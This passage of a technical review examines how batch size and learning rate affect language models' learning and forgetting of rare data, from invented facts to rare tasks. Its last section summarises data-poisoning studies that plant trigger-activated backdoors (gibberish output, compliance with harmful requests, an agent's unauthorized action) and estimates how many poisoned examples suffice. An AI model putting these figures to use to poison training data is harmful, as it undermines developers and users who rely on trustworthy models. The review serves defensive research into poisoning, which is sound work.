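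Extending the line to zero gives an estimate of when the whole gain will be gone. The paper uses this to form a hypothesis about what a model can learn. If a fact returns before its last gain has disappeared, the gains add up and the model eventually learns the fact. If the interval is longer, each gain vanishes before the next one arrives, and further training doesn't help. The paper calls the longest interval that still allows learning the "learnability threshold", and suggests that it explains why language models know so little about obscure subjects.

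### Batches of 2,048 and 128 sequences

OLMo's usual batch had 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 4.2 million tokens. Chang and colleagues resumed training from the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints with only 128 sequences per batch, or 262,144 tokens. With the small batch, effectivity was higher, meaning each exposure taught the model more, but the model also forgot faster. The table gives the decay constants and the estimated points of complete forgetting for the checkpoint at 500 billion tokens. The last two columns give the large-batch estimate of that point divided by the small-batch estimate, in tokens and in steps.

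| Passages | Probe | Decay constant, 2,048 | Decay constant, 128 | All forgotten, 2,048 (billion tokens) | All forgotten, 128 (billion tokens) | Ratio in tokens | Ratio in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Exact | 0.25 | 0.31 | 105 | 2.8 | 37 | 2.3 |
| Repeated | Paraphrased | 0.25 | 0.29 | 95 | 3.1 | 31 | 1.9 |
| Repeated | Composed | 0.20 | 0.26 | 209 | 3.0 | 71 | 4.4 |
| Reworded | Exact | 0.21 | 0.31 | 234 | 2.8 | 85 | 5.3 |
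| Reworded | Paraphrased | 0.23 | 0.32 | 87 | 2.5 | 35 | 2.2 |
| Reworded | Composed | 0.15 | 0.26 | 759 | 1.9 | 398 | 25 |

Complete forgetting takes dozens of times as many tokens with the large batch as with the small one. A factor of 16 comes from the batch size itself, because each large-batch step uses 16 times as many tokens. Measured in steps, most of the ratios are between 2 and 5. At the other two checkpoints, they range from 0.6 to 41. Both values below 1 come from repeated passages at the earliest checkpoint, where the model would have forgotten in fewer steps with the large batch.

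For a developer with a fixed data mixture, tokens are a more useful measure than steps, because batch size barely changes the number of tokens between exposures. Covering that gap in a sixteenth of the steps is therefore a real advantage of the larger batch.

The fitted lines show how large this advantage is over shorter gaps. Retainability is about a × log₁₀(T₀/T), where T is the number of tokens since the last peak and T₀ is the estimated point of complete forgetting, both in billions. For paraphrased probes of reworded passages, a gap of 300 million tokens lasts 72 steps with the large batch, and the model keeps 0.23 × log₁₀(87/0.3), or about 57% of its gain. With the small batch, the same gap lasts 1,144 steps, and the model keeps 0.32 × log₁₀(2.45/0.3), or about 29%. The difference disappears after an equal number of steps. At 1,000 steps, the fitted lines give 30% for the large batch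 and 31% for the small one.

Over the period that Chang and colleagues measured, the larger batch seems to have protected these facts mainly by reducing the number of steps between exposures. The difference looks bigger in the threshold because extending the line magnifies small differences in slope.

A higher retained share doesn't necessarily leave the model with more knowledge, either. In the example, if the small-batch model had gained about twice as much by the last peak, the two models would have retained equal gains after 300 million tokens. Chang and colleagues report gains and retention separately and don't calculate which batch size leaves more of a fact in the model after a given amount of data.

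### The learning rate stayed the same

Chang and colleagues started both runs at the learning rate stored with each checkpoint, for example 0.000237 at 500 billion tokens. The square-root rule that many developers follow would have cut this rate to a quarter for the small batch. The small-batch model therefore took unusually large steps for its batch size, which probably made it learn more from each exposure and forget faster. This fits their finding that repeated passages faded more slowly at the latest checkpoint, where the learning rate was lowest, but not when they trained all three checkpoints at one constant rate.

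Other work supports this reading. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that when a model learns new facts, its old knowledge temporarily collapses, and that higher learning rates deepen the collapse. In the fine-tuning runs of *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), models trained with a batch size of 16 retained old abilities as well as those trained with larger batches did, as long as the learning rate was low enough.

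Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Octen-WebGR*, come closest to the missing experiment. They train language models to answer a search query with a short identifier for the right web page, so that the model itself serves as the index. Their batch-size test used 32 million pages with two queries each, and they showed the model every query exactly twice, for a total of 128 million training samples. They retrained a 0.6-billion-parameter model at half to four times the usual batch size, and a 4-billion-parameter model at twice the usual size. They left the learning rate unchanged in some runs and scaled it in proportion to the batch size in others.

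When the learning rate was scaled in proportion to batch size, forgetting tracked the sum of the learning rates over the steps after an exposure. As that sum grew from about 0.035 to 0.21, the smaller model kept 67 to 72% of its gain on the first half of the identifier, and the larger model kept 65 to 66%, regardless of batch size. Doubling both the batch size and the learning rate gives the same sum after the same number of samples, so enlarging the batch in this way did not reduce forgetting of the rare pairs.

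Doubling both the batch size and the learning rate improved what the models learned from each exposure. With this change, the 4-billion-parameter model ranked the right page first for 43.5% of the trained queries, up from 37.9%. When the learning rate stayed the same, a larger batch led to worse recall than the original one. No run raised the learning rate alone, so part of the improvement may be due to the higher rate.

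A longer training run in the same paper suggests that the number of steps matters little in itself. The model trained for about 5,900 more steps after its only exposure to some pairs, while the learning rate fell, and remembered them as well as pairs it was shown later. Xu, Zhang and colleagues explain this by how far the weights move, which depends on the learning rate because Adam's updates are roughly proportional to it at any batch size.

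If OLMo forgets in the same way, the advantage that Chang and colleagues found depends on how the learning rate changes with batch size. As the batch grows, the sum of the learning rates over a given amount of data shrinks most if the rate stays unchanged, less with square-root scaling and not at all with proportional scaling. A large batch would then slow forgetting only to the extent that the developer raises the learning rate less than proportionally, which also weakens each exposure. However, the Octen experiments cover only a fourfold increase in batch size, in models that learn two-token answers, so they don't establish whether ordinary pretraining works the same way.

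### Other gaps in the evidence

The small-batch run also differed because Chang and colleagues reset the optimizer's memory of past gradients, which made the first steps unstable and spoiled the results for passages shown only once. The reset probably doesn't explain the faster forgetting. Their runs at one constant learning rate also used 128 sequences per batch but restored the optimizer's memory, and the decay constants for the 500-billion-token checkpoint were almost the same, between 0.27 and 0.31.

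The gain per exposure is harder to interpret. All 120 passages seem to have shared one run. If so, they would have appeared in 6% of the sequences in the first large batch that contained them, but 94% in the first small batch. A training step on a batch with so many invented encyclopedia entries may make the model better at predicting such entries in general, which would raise the scores even if the model hadn't learned the particular fact.

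The threshold is extrapolated far beyond the measurements. With the large batch, 1,500 steps of ordinary text amount to about 6.3 billion tokens, and the table's estimated points of complete forgetting lie 14 to 120 times further out. If these estimates hold, a fact that appears once every 10 billion tokens could be learned with the large batch but not with the small one, even though a run of 15 trillion tokens would include 1,500 exposures to it. But a line that is straight over 1,500 steps may well flatten later, and then some trace of the fact would survive and accumulate. *Learning Under Forgetting* (2026), for instance, presents a theory in which retention depends on the ratio between how strongly exposures reinforce a pattern and how quickly it fades. Under that theory, rarer patterns end up weaker, but there is no sharp limit beyond which learning fails.

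Comparing two batch sizes also can't show where the benefit stops. In *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025), a tiny network learning a curve from 40 data points forgot less as the batch size grew to 10, but larger batches made little further difference. Kimi K2's batch is sixteen times as large as the larger OLMo batch, and nobody has tested whether forgetting slows further between those two sizes.

No later work seems to have repeated the comparison of 2,048 and 128 sequences on OLMo. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, reused the invented passages while training a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from scratch on 210 billion tokens. Every 1,000 steps, an algorithm checked how well the model knew the facts and adjusted how often they appeared. About 26 million tokens of these passages, 0.012% of the data, were enough for the model to answer 25% of the questions about the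 facts correctly. In a separate test on whole batches of ordinary text, the model's loss on a batch was lowest about 25 steps after training on that batch and then slowly rose, much as Chang and colleagues had found. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that batch size affects the speed of forgetting, but they didn't vary batch size.

Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, did vary the batch size, in an experiment on how models extend facts from one thing to similar ones. They invented eight creatures with nonsense names and arranged them in a family tree, so that close relatives shared more properties. The model learned one further property for a single creature. They then tested whether it also expected the creature's nearest relative to have this property, and whether it expected this more strongly than properties it had learned for distant relatives. They resumed training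 a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and added four sequences of such facts to every batch for 5,000 steps. They ran this once with 32 sequences per batch and once with 1,024, keeping everything else the same.

At both batch sizes, the model gave the highest probability to facts it had seen, a lower one to the same property in a close relative, and the lowest to properties that belonged to distant relatives. With the large batch, it gave all of these lower probabilities and took longer to distinguish close relatives from distant ones. Sobotka and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since the invented facts fell from about 2–4% of the tokens to about 0.1%. They therefore compare effect sizes only between runs with the same batch size.

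This agrees with the weaker learning per exposure that Chang and colleagues saw with the large batch. It isn't evidence about forgetting, because every batch contained the facts, with no gap between exposures. When the facts stopped appearing, the small-batch model lost both the facts and the pattern of generalization within a few hundred steps, despite 5,000 steps of training on them. The large-batch run had no such test.

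### How far a refusal resembles an invented fact

Invented facts and refusals can both depend on a small number of examples that ordinary text does little to reinforce, and updates made for that text can undo both. Chang and colleagues' method would also apply directly to refusals. A developer could track the probability that a model begins to refuse a harmful request before and after each exposure, and measure how quickly the gain fades at different batch sizes.

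A fact has one right completion, while a refusal has to work for many requests the model has never seen, without spreading to harmless ones. Chang and colleagues' composed probes come closest to testing this kind of generalization. The large batch had its biggest advantage on these probes, but the straight line also fitted them least well. A higher log probability doesn't guarantee different behaviour, and Chang and colleagues did not test what the models wrote. *Believe It or Not*, by Slocum, Minder and colleagues, sets a higher standard for implanted facts, which includes whether a model applies them in estimates several logical steps away, and an honesty norm would have to meet at least that standard.

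The variety of the examples may matter more for such generalization than the number of exposures. In the Octen experiments, Xu, Zhang and colleagues gave each page sixteen training samples, either two queries repeated eight times each or sixteen different queries used once each. On new queries, the model found the right page 18.6% of the time after the repeated samples and 30.6% after the varied ones. In OLMo, rewording the passages slowed forgetting with the large batch but barely did so with the small batch.

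Other training data also conflicts with refusals in a way that it doesn't with invented facts. Much ordinary text shows people answering the question they were asked, but nothing in the rest of OLMo's data contradicts the invented facts about the government of Mars. Chang and colleagues expect the learnability threshold to vary with how much other data support or contradict a fact. Sobotka and colleagues tested a direct conflict by training models on one family tree and then on another that grouped the same creatures differently. The models gradually forgot the first grouping, and they learned the second less well than models that had never seen the first. A refusal norm that conflicts with habits from pretraining may be similarly hard to teach, so OLMo could need to see examples of it at shorter intervals than it needs for an invented fact.

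## Rare tasks seen at even or widely spaced intervals

Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted to explain why larger models learn rare tasks that smaller models fail to learn, no matter how long they train. They varied the interval between exposures to rare tasks while keeping the total amount of rare data the same. They attribute the difference to interference from common tasks, which leaves a small model starting almost from scratch at each exposure to a rare one.

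### Which features a network keeps

Their main experiments use an artificial problem whose best solution they can calculate. Each input is a list of 1,024 random numbers. There are usually 32 regression tasks, and for each one the network predicts quantities that depend on a separate part of the list. Within a task, some features (directions in the input) affect the answer strongly and others weakly. In most runs, the frequency of the kth task is proportional to 1/k², so the most common task makes up 62% of the examples and the rarest 0.06%.

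The network passes every input through a shared layer of N neurons, and a separate output layer for each task turns the result into an answer. If there are more features than neurons, the network has to leave some out. Each omitted feature raises the average loss by its utility:

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

The network with the lowest loss therefore keeps the N features with the highest utility, which can include a strong feature from a rare task over a weak one from a more common task. For example, a feature of strength 0.5 in a task that makes up 1% of the data has a utility of 0.005, while a feature of strength 0.01 in a task that makes up 10% has a utility of only 0.001.

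Huang and colleagues checked this with tasks that each had one feature, all of equal strength. A network with N neurons should then learn exactly the N most common tasks, and the results matched this prediction almost perfectly across 17 widths from 1 to 64 neurons. In the main setup, the tasks the network hadn't learned were still near their starting loss even after a million steps, ten times the usual number.

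### How common updates undo a rare feature

The paper's smallest example has one neuron and two tasks. Let θ be the angle by which the neuron leans away from the common task's feature and towards the rare one's. When θ is small, each step on the common task multiplies it by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. After a gap of G such steps,

θ after the gap ≈ e^(−2ηG) × θ before the gap

With a learning rate of 0.001, about 82% of the lean remains after 100 steps and 8% after 1,280. When Huang and colleagues added a second neuron, each neuron specialized in a different task, and the rare task kept its neuron even though it supplied only a tenth of the examples.

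Huang and colleagues prove that the gradient from the common tasks can't be longer than 2√(λδ), where λ is the highest utility among the common features and δ is the part of the common tasks that the network hasn't yet captured. Wider networks also benefit from this bound, because they capture more of the common tasks, which shrinks δ and makes the common updates too weak to do much damage. Language differs in that even a perfect model can't predict every next word, so single examples of common text go on producing gradients after the model has learned all it can from them.

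### The same exposures, further apart

To isolate the effect of the gap, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for G steps and then returned it in a single batch with G times the usual number of rare examples:

rare examples in the returning batch = G × batch size × frequency

The batch size was 512, and the gaps ranged from 64 to 1,280 steps. At a frequency of 0.0006, one batch contains about 20 rare examples after the shortest gap and about 390, or three quarters of the batch, after the longest. Total exposure is the same in both cases.

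Huang and colleagues measured how much of the rare task's signal the shared layer captured, on a scale from 0 for a random layer to 1 for complete capture. At every width from 32 to 256 neurons, longer gaps left less signal at the end of training, and the drop was steepest in narrow networks. With a gap of 1,280 steps, a narrow network gained some signal at each injection but lost nearly all of it before the next, while a wide network kept enough for later injections to add to. No gap length did much harm to the common tasks. The pattern also held when the researchers made the rarer tasks more complex. In that case, medium-width networks learned the least useful task only if the gaps were short.

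Besides forgetting, a smaller total push from the rare examples may help explain why long gaps did worse. The experiment used AdamW, a variant of Adam, and capped the length of each gradient. In plain gradient descent, 390 rare examples in one step push the weights about as far as 390 separate exposures would. With an adaptive optimizer and a cap on the gradient, they probably push the weights much less than that. The drop in signal between injections is direct evidence of forgetting, but the scores at the end of training do not separate the two effects.

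Developers face a milder form of the same choice when they combine datasets. According to *PiKE* (2025), early multitask training of language models often drew each batch from a single task, but recent studies of large models generally find that mixing tasks within every batch works better. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that models forgot synthetic data when it appeared only at the start of training, but not when it made up 5% of every batch.

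### OLMo models from 4 million to 4 billion parameters

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo models of five sizes from scratch on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, with two invented tasks inserted. For the comparison task, they picked 100 tokens at random and gave them a secret order. Each example consisted of two of these tokens followed by a label for whether the first ranked below the second, as in "address analyze pony", where "pony" is the label. They held out half of the 10,000 possible pairs for testing, so a model could do well on those only by working out the order. The other task was addition modulo 100, with each token standing for a hidden number.

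With 10 to 100 comparison instances per batch of 4.2 million tokens, models of all sizes had a similar loss on the task when they had the same loss on ordinary text. With only one instance per batch, the smaller models stopped improving at the task one after another, while the larger ones kept improving. Larger models also scored better on the unseen pairs, so they had done more than memorize instances.

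For the gap test, the researchers inserted one instance in every batch, 10 in every 10th batch, 20 in every 20th, 50 in every 50th or 100 in every 100th. Short gaps made almost no difference to the loss on the task, but long gaps raised it. To save compute, they cut the sequences to 512 tokens, so a batch held about 524,000 tokens. A hundred instances of four tokens each, including an end marker, make up less than 0.1% of that. Unlike in the artificial problem, the effect therefore doesn't depend on the rare task dominating a batch.

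A gap of 100 batches is still short, because forgetting continues far beyond the range that Huang and colleagues tested. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports that in OLMo 2, the trace of a single exposure to a document had fallen to 19% of its peak after 12,000 to 16,000 updates.

They also looked for interference in the gradients. They used the gradient over all 10,000 pairs to estimate which direction of weight change would improve the comparison task, then measured its cosine similarity to the gradients of actual batches. They included only the first-layer neurons with the largest task gradients. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In batches that contained the task, it was 0.08 ± 0.02 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 ± 0.04 for the 300-million-parameter model. For the 20-million-parameter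 model, it varied widely from batch to batch whether or not the task was present.

The gradient from ordinary text alone had a similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09 with the task direction in the 20-million-parameter model, compared with 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model. Huang and colleagues conclude that ordinary text interferes with the task in the small model but barely does so in the large one.

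The contrast between the smallest and largest of these three models is convincing, but the range for the middle one reaches down to zero. The positive similarity is also odd, because it means that ordinary text pushed the weights in the task's favour on average. The harm must therefore come from the swings around that average, which Huang and colleagues describe as random collisions.

Performance can fall between injections even when the model retains the knowledge. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* traces the temporary collapse in recall of old facts to a shift of all the model's old representations in the same direction. Subtracting this shift in a small transformer eliminated the collapse. But the collapse occurred only when the answers to the new facts came from one part of the vocabulary. When the new answers were spread over the whole vocabulary, recall of the old facts eroded slowly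 and lastingly instead, and ordinary pretraining text looks more like this second case.

### Size helps when it leaves room

A model's unused capacity matters more than its number of parameters. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained small models and then fine-tuned them on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. One pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had little capacity left, and it got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. Developers now train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run, and by this reasoning those models would be the worst at retaining rare examples.

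Limited capacity can also produce a sharp threshold. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text. A 70-million-parameter model recalled almost none of the biographical facts when biographies made up 25% or less of the data, but 58% of them when the share was 45%. At 20%, recall stayed near zero even after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues explain this much as Huang and colleagues do. The model uses its limited capacity wherever that reduces the loss most, and below the threshold, learning another biography reduces the loss less than using the same capacity for web text.

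As a remedy, they tried dropping some of the biographies and repeating the others more often. With biographies fixed at 20% of the training data, a 410-million-parameter model recalled 0.4% of the facts in the full set when it trained on all 1.28 million biographies, 1.2% when it trained on 800,000, and 40% when it trained on 720,000. The threshold therefore lay between 720,000 and 800,000 biographies.

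### From gaps to batch size

For a kind of example that again makes up one sequence in 100,000, enlarging the batch from 1,024 to 16,384 sequences shortens the average gap between steps that include it from 98 steps to 6.6. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that this should help, though the benefit again depends on the learning rate.

In the formula for the single neuron, the gap between exposures appears only in the product ηG, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps in the gap. Suppose that with the small batch, common updates erase 86% of a rare feature between exposures. With a batch 16 times larger, they would still erase 86% if the learning rate rose sixteenfold, in proportion to the batch size. They would erase 39% if the rate rose fourfold, following the square-root rule, and 12% if it didn't change.

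However, raising the rate less than proportionally also weakens each exposure. A rough calculation for plain gradient descent indicates how the two changes combine. Let each rare example push the feature up by η/B times a fixed amount a, where B is the batch size, and let common data pull it back by a fraction cη at each step. With n common examples between exposures, the feature settles into a cycle of jumps and declines, and its average level over the cycle is

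average level = a / (c × n)

The batch size and learning rate do not appear in the result and affect only how widely the feature's level swings and how long it takes to settle. In the example, the level swings between 0.31 and 2.3 times its average with the small batch, and between 0.77 and 1.27 times with the large batch and square-root scaling. With the large batch, it takes about four times as many exposures to settle, and a very rare kind of example may never appear that many times. Chang and colleagues observed the same tradeoff of weaker learning for slower forgetting in OLMo.

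By the same arithmetic, Huang and colleagues should have found that the gap had no effect on the average level, since an injection G times as strong arrives once every G steps. They found a marked effect, so constant rates of learning and forgetting can't fully explain the result. They suggest that whatever survives one gap makes the next injection more productive. That would favour larger batches, because the feature would fade less between injections. If the cause was instead the optimizer's weak response to batches crowded with injected examples, the result is much weaker evidence about batch size. Measuring the score just before an injection would also make long gaps look worse than they are.

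The experiment tests only part of the inference. At a fixed batch size, spreading a given number of rare examples over many steps works better than bunching them. But longer gaps in this experiment also contained more common data and moved the weights further, so the results can't show which of the two made longer gaps harmful. Enlarging the batch reduces the number of common steps between exposures but leaves the amount of common data the same, and Huang and colleagues did not test that change.

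Gu and colleagues varied the batch size in a side test, using 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences. They kept the share of biographies and the number of passes over them constant. The smaller batches gave slightly higher recall at shares of 40% and 80%, probably because they allowed more updates. Gu and colleagues conclude that recall depends on how often a biography appears per token rather than per step.

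Their figures imply that at a share of 40% the same biography recurred about every 80 million tokens. That is roughly every 150 steps with the smallest batch and every 38 with the largest, and the shorter gap brought no visible benefit. They don't mention adjusting the learning rate for batch size. If they didn't adjust it, the large-batch models had a quarter as many updates at the same rate, and retuning the rate might have closed or reversed the difference in results.

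*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) similarly reports that induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, form after fewer tokens when the batch is smaller. But almost any text trains this skill. In Gu and colleagues' test, too, every batch was full of biographies, so the model kept training on their general form between appearances of any particular person. A model gets no such training between exposures to a kind of example that makes up one sequence in 100,000, so a shorter gap could matter more for those examples.

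## Backdoors from a few hundred poisoned documents

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants through training data and that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called a trigger. An attacker who posts documents on the web controls only a tiny share of a model's training data, so backdoor experiments are also experiments on learning from rare data. Some use larger models than the studies of invented facts, and they test the model's behaviour as well as the probabilities it assigns.

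### The same count at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. In separate runs, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that much data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and used three random seeds per combination, for a total of 72 models.

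The poisoned documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger. Each model continued 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and the attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200.

Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor emerged after a similar number of poisoned documents in every run, and this pattern was clearest in the runs with 500.

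The larger models were also trained on more data, so their greater ability to learn from few examples could have hidden an effect of dilution, as Souly and colleagues acknowledge. But models of the same size gave similar results with half and with twice the usual amount of clean data, which suggests that any such effect is small.

In the runs with 250 poisoned documents, the average distance between them ranged from 24 million tokens in the shortest run to about a billion in the longest. Both are below 1.9 billion tokens, the shortest estimate for complete forgetting at OLMo's 500-billion-token checkpoint. If backdoors fade at a similar speed, each poisoned document arrived, on average, before the effect of the previous one had disappeared.

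Souly and colleagues don't state the batch size or learning rate for these 72 models. If the larger models had larger batches, which is common but only a guess here, the constant count of poisoned documents would already hold across several batch sizes.

### A hundred times as much clean data in fine-tuning

The fine-tuning runs trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The reported settings were a batch size of 32, a constant learning rate of 0.00005 and a single pass over 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the unwanted behaviour occurs, again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

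With a fixed batch size, changing the amount of clean data also changes how many training steps contain poisoned examples and how far apart those steps are. If 100 of 1,000 examples are poisoned, about 30 of the 31 steps contain poison, usually several examples at once. If 100 of 100,000 are poisoned, about 98 of the 3,125 steps contain poison, almost always a single example, and these steps are on average 32 steps apart. The larger dataset gives the model about three times as many steps on poisoned data, but much more clean training between them. Either these two changes roughly cancelled out or neither had much effect.

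Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface to switch from English to German after a trigger. The batch size was 1, so each poisoned example was the only example in its training step. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula in which the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, though they warn that other formulas could fit as well.

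The learning rate mattered far more than the amount of clean data. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, lowering the rate sixteenfold raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

### Crowding poisoned sequences into one batch

Souly and colleagues also resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model from EleutherAI, from a checkpoint halfway through its original training. They kept the original batch size of 1,024 sequences, or 2.1 million tokens, and again taught the model to switch to German. Each poisoned batch contained about 102, 256 or 512 poisoned sequences, a per-batch density of 10%, 25% or 50%. Poisoned batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth step.

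At a given density, the model needed the same number of poisoned sequences however often the poisoned batches came. A few clean steps between them did not visibly hinder learning, much as short gaps barely mattered in Huang and colleagues' OLMo experiment. With denser batches, the model needed more poisoned sequences in total but slightly fewer steps. It evidently learned somewhat more from a batch with 512 poisoned sequences than from one with 102, but far less than five times as much.

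Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model must take a certain number of separate gradient steps on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour. The gradients in one batch are all computed from the same weights, so many similar sequences in that batch largely repeat the same correction. The steps don't have to be consecutive, since clean batches in between made no difference.

The paper leaves the hypothesis to future work and notes that the effect appears only when a batch contains many poisoned sequences, which it describes as unlikely in a realistic attack. An optimizer that discounts repeated examples within a batch could produce the same pattern. The experiment also varied the density of poisoned sequences at a single batch size. Enlarging a randomly mixed batch is a different change, because it doesn't raise the density of rare data.

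### The same documents in batches of 60 million tokens

Suppose the 13-billion-parameter model had trained on its 260 billion tokens in batches of 60 million. The run would have taken 4,333 steps, and 250 randomly placed documents would have fallen into about

4,333 × [1 − (1 − 1/4,333)²⁵⁰] ≈ 243

different steps. Sharing would cost the attacker only about seven separate steps, so even if the hypothesis is right, crowding would hardly weaken the attack. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, nearly every document would have a step to itself. The average gap would then be about 1,000 steps or 60 billion tokens, far longer than in any of the runs by Souly and colleagues, and forgetting could matter more.

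Batch size can also affect how much each poisoned document changes the model's weights. A poisoned document of average length, 1,680 tokens, makes up 0.042% of a batch of 4 million tokens but 0.0028% of a batch of 60 million. Under plain gradient descent, its effect on the weights would fall to a fifteenth if the learning rate stayed the same, and to about a quarter if the learning rate rose with the square root of the batch size.

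The learning-rate test on GPT-3.5 Turbo gives a rough idea of how many more poisoned examples an attacker would need at larger batch sizes. When steps are small, sixteen single-example steps at a sixteenth of the learning rate move the weights about as far as one step on all sixteen examples at the full rate. Lowering the rate sixteenfold at a batch size of 1 therefore resembles enlarging the batch sixteenfold at an unchanged rate. In the test, the attack needed only 4.5 times as many poisoned examples when the rate was lowered sixteenfold. If the relation follows a power law, a batch sixteen times as large with square-root scaling of the learning rate would need about 2.1 times as many.

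This comparison is only a rough guide, because OpenAI doesn't disclose the optimizer or the fine-tuning method, and the dataset had only 1,000 examples. It suggests that a very large batch might raise the number of poisoned examples needed by a moderate factor without stopping the attack.

### Two tests that varied the batch size

*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) tested batch sizes from 1 to 32 on models that describe code in words. Smaller batches made the backdoor stronger. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the average attack success rate fell from more than 80% at a batch size of 1 to less than 5% at 32. The paper's explanation is that small batches give the model more updates on poisoned examples, with less interference from clean ones.

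However, the number of poisoned updates can't explain the drop at this share. In a random batch of 32, a poisoned example has about a 3% chance of sharing the batch with another, so nearly every one still gets its own update. But each example's weight in the average falls 32-fold. The models also got worse at their ordinary task as the batch grew, and one model's summaries became nearly useless. That would be expected if the learning rate stayed the same and the large-batch models' parameters changed too little. The result may therefore reflect undertraining as much as anything specific to rare data.

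Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found the opposite with a much fainter signal. They told the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for prompts containing a certain user name. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 500 of these lists, mixed with 100,000 lists written without the instruction. No list contains a word of German, but such training can still pass on the habit, so that the new model answers this user in German. All runs made ten passes over the data:

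| Batch size | Steps | Poisoned examples per batch | Highest success rate in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 62,800 | 0.08 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 32 | about 31,400 | 0.16 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 64 | about 15,700 | 0.32 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 128 | about 7,850 | 0.64 | 30%, 0%, 0% |
| 256 | about 3,930 | 1.27 | 24%, 2%, 24% |

All of these runs seem to have used the same learning rate. Between one poisoned example and the next, the model with the smallest batch took sixteen times as many steps as the one with the largest. If forgetting tracks the sum of the learning rates over the steps taken, as it did in the Octen experiments, the small-batch models would have forgotten far more.

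Clarke and colleagues point out that the backdoor first appears near a batch size of about 201, where each batch contains one poisoned example on average. Their other runs don't support a strict requirement of one per batch. With 1,500 poisoned examples and a batch size of 128, the backdoor's success rate peaked at 42% to 62% even when clean data had reduced the average to 0.48 per batch.

Results with only 500 poisoned examples are also noisy. A separate set of three runs at a batch size of 128 reached an average peak of 21%, about twice the average in the table. All nine runs with batches of 64 or fewer failed, which is more convincing than any difference between batches of 128 and 256.

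Neither test appears to have retuned the learning rate for each batch size. Their results conflict in a similar way to those for the medical cases and the repeated books. The code models probably learned too little from each exposure, whereas the small-batch Qwen models more likely forgot too much between exposures.

### Count and share in later experiments

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the amounts of poisoned and benign data separately in 161 fine-tuning runs with a batch size of 32. Their model was a 4-billion-parameter agent that could run commands, and the poisoned examples trained it to take an unauthorized action under a certain condition. They considered the backdoor installed if it worked on at least 90% of the triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when poisoned examples made up 49% of the data.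 Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

Near this threshold, the results depended heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in random seed finished with almost identical training losses, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The amount of benign data varied only fourfold, so this experiment is a weaker test of dilution than the Llama runs, where it varied a hundredfold.

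The share of poisoned data did affect how precisely the backdoor worked. Among models that acquired the backdoor after training on at least as much benign as poisoned data, 31 of 36 performed the unwanted action on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor formed only when the training data included clean examples. A model trained on 5,000 poisoned number lists alone never answered in German. After they added 100,000 clean lists, it answered in German on 72% of prompts with the trigger name. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone didn't help, and 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

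Their explanation is that the user name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so the model can't tell which of them the German habit belongs to. Clean lists show the same task without the name and resolve the ambiguity. General instruction data, which doesn't resemble the number task, had no such effect. A simple regression model captures the idea:

strength of the backdoor = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)]

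Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent resistance to changing the original model, with a much smaller than c. When similar clean data is plentiful, the last term disappears and the strength approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. The formula doesn't include batch size, and it doesn't predict that too much clean data can weaken the backdoor again. With 500 poisoned lists, the peak success rates of two runs fell from 10% and 24% to 0% and 2% as the number of clean lists increased from 25,000 to 200,000.

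These experiments suggest that each behaviour has its own minimum count:

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Batch size | Clean data | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
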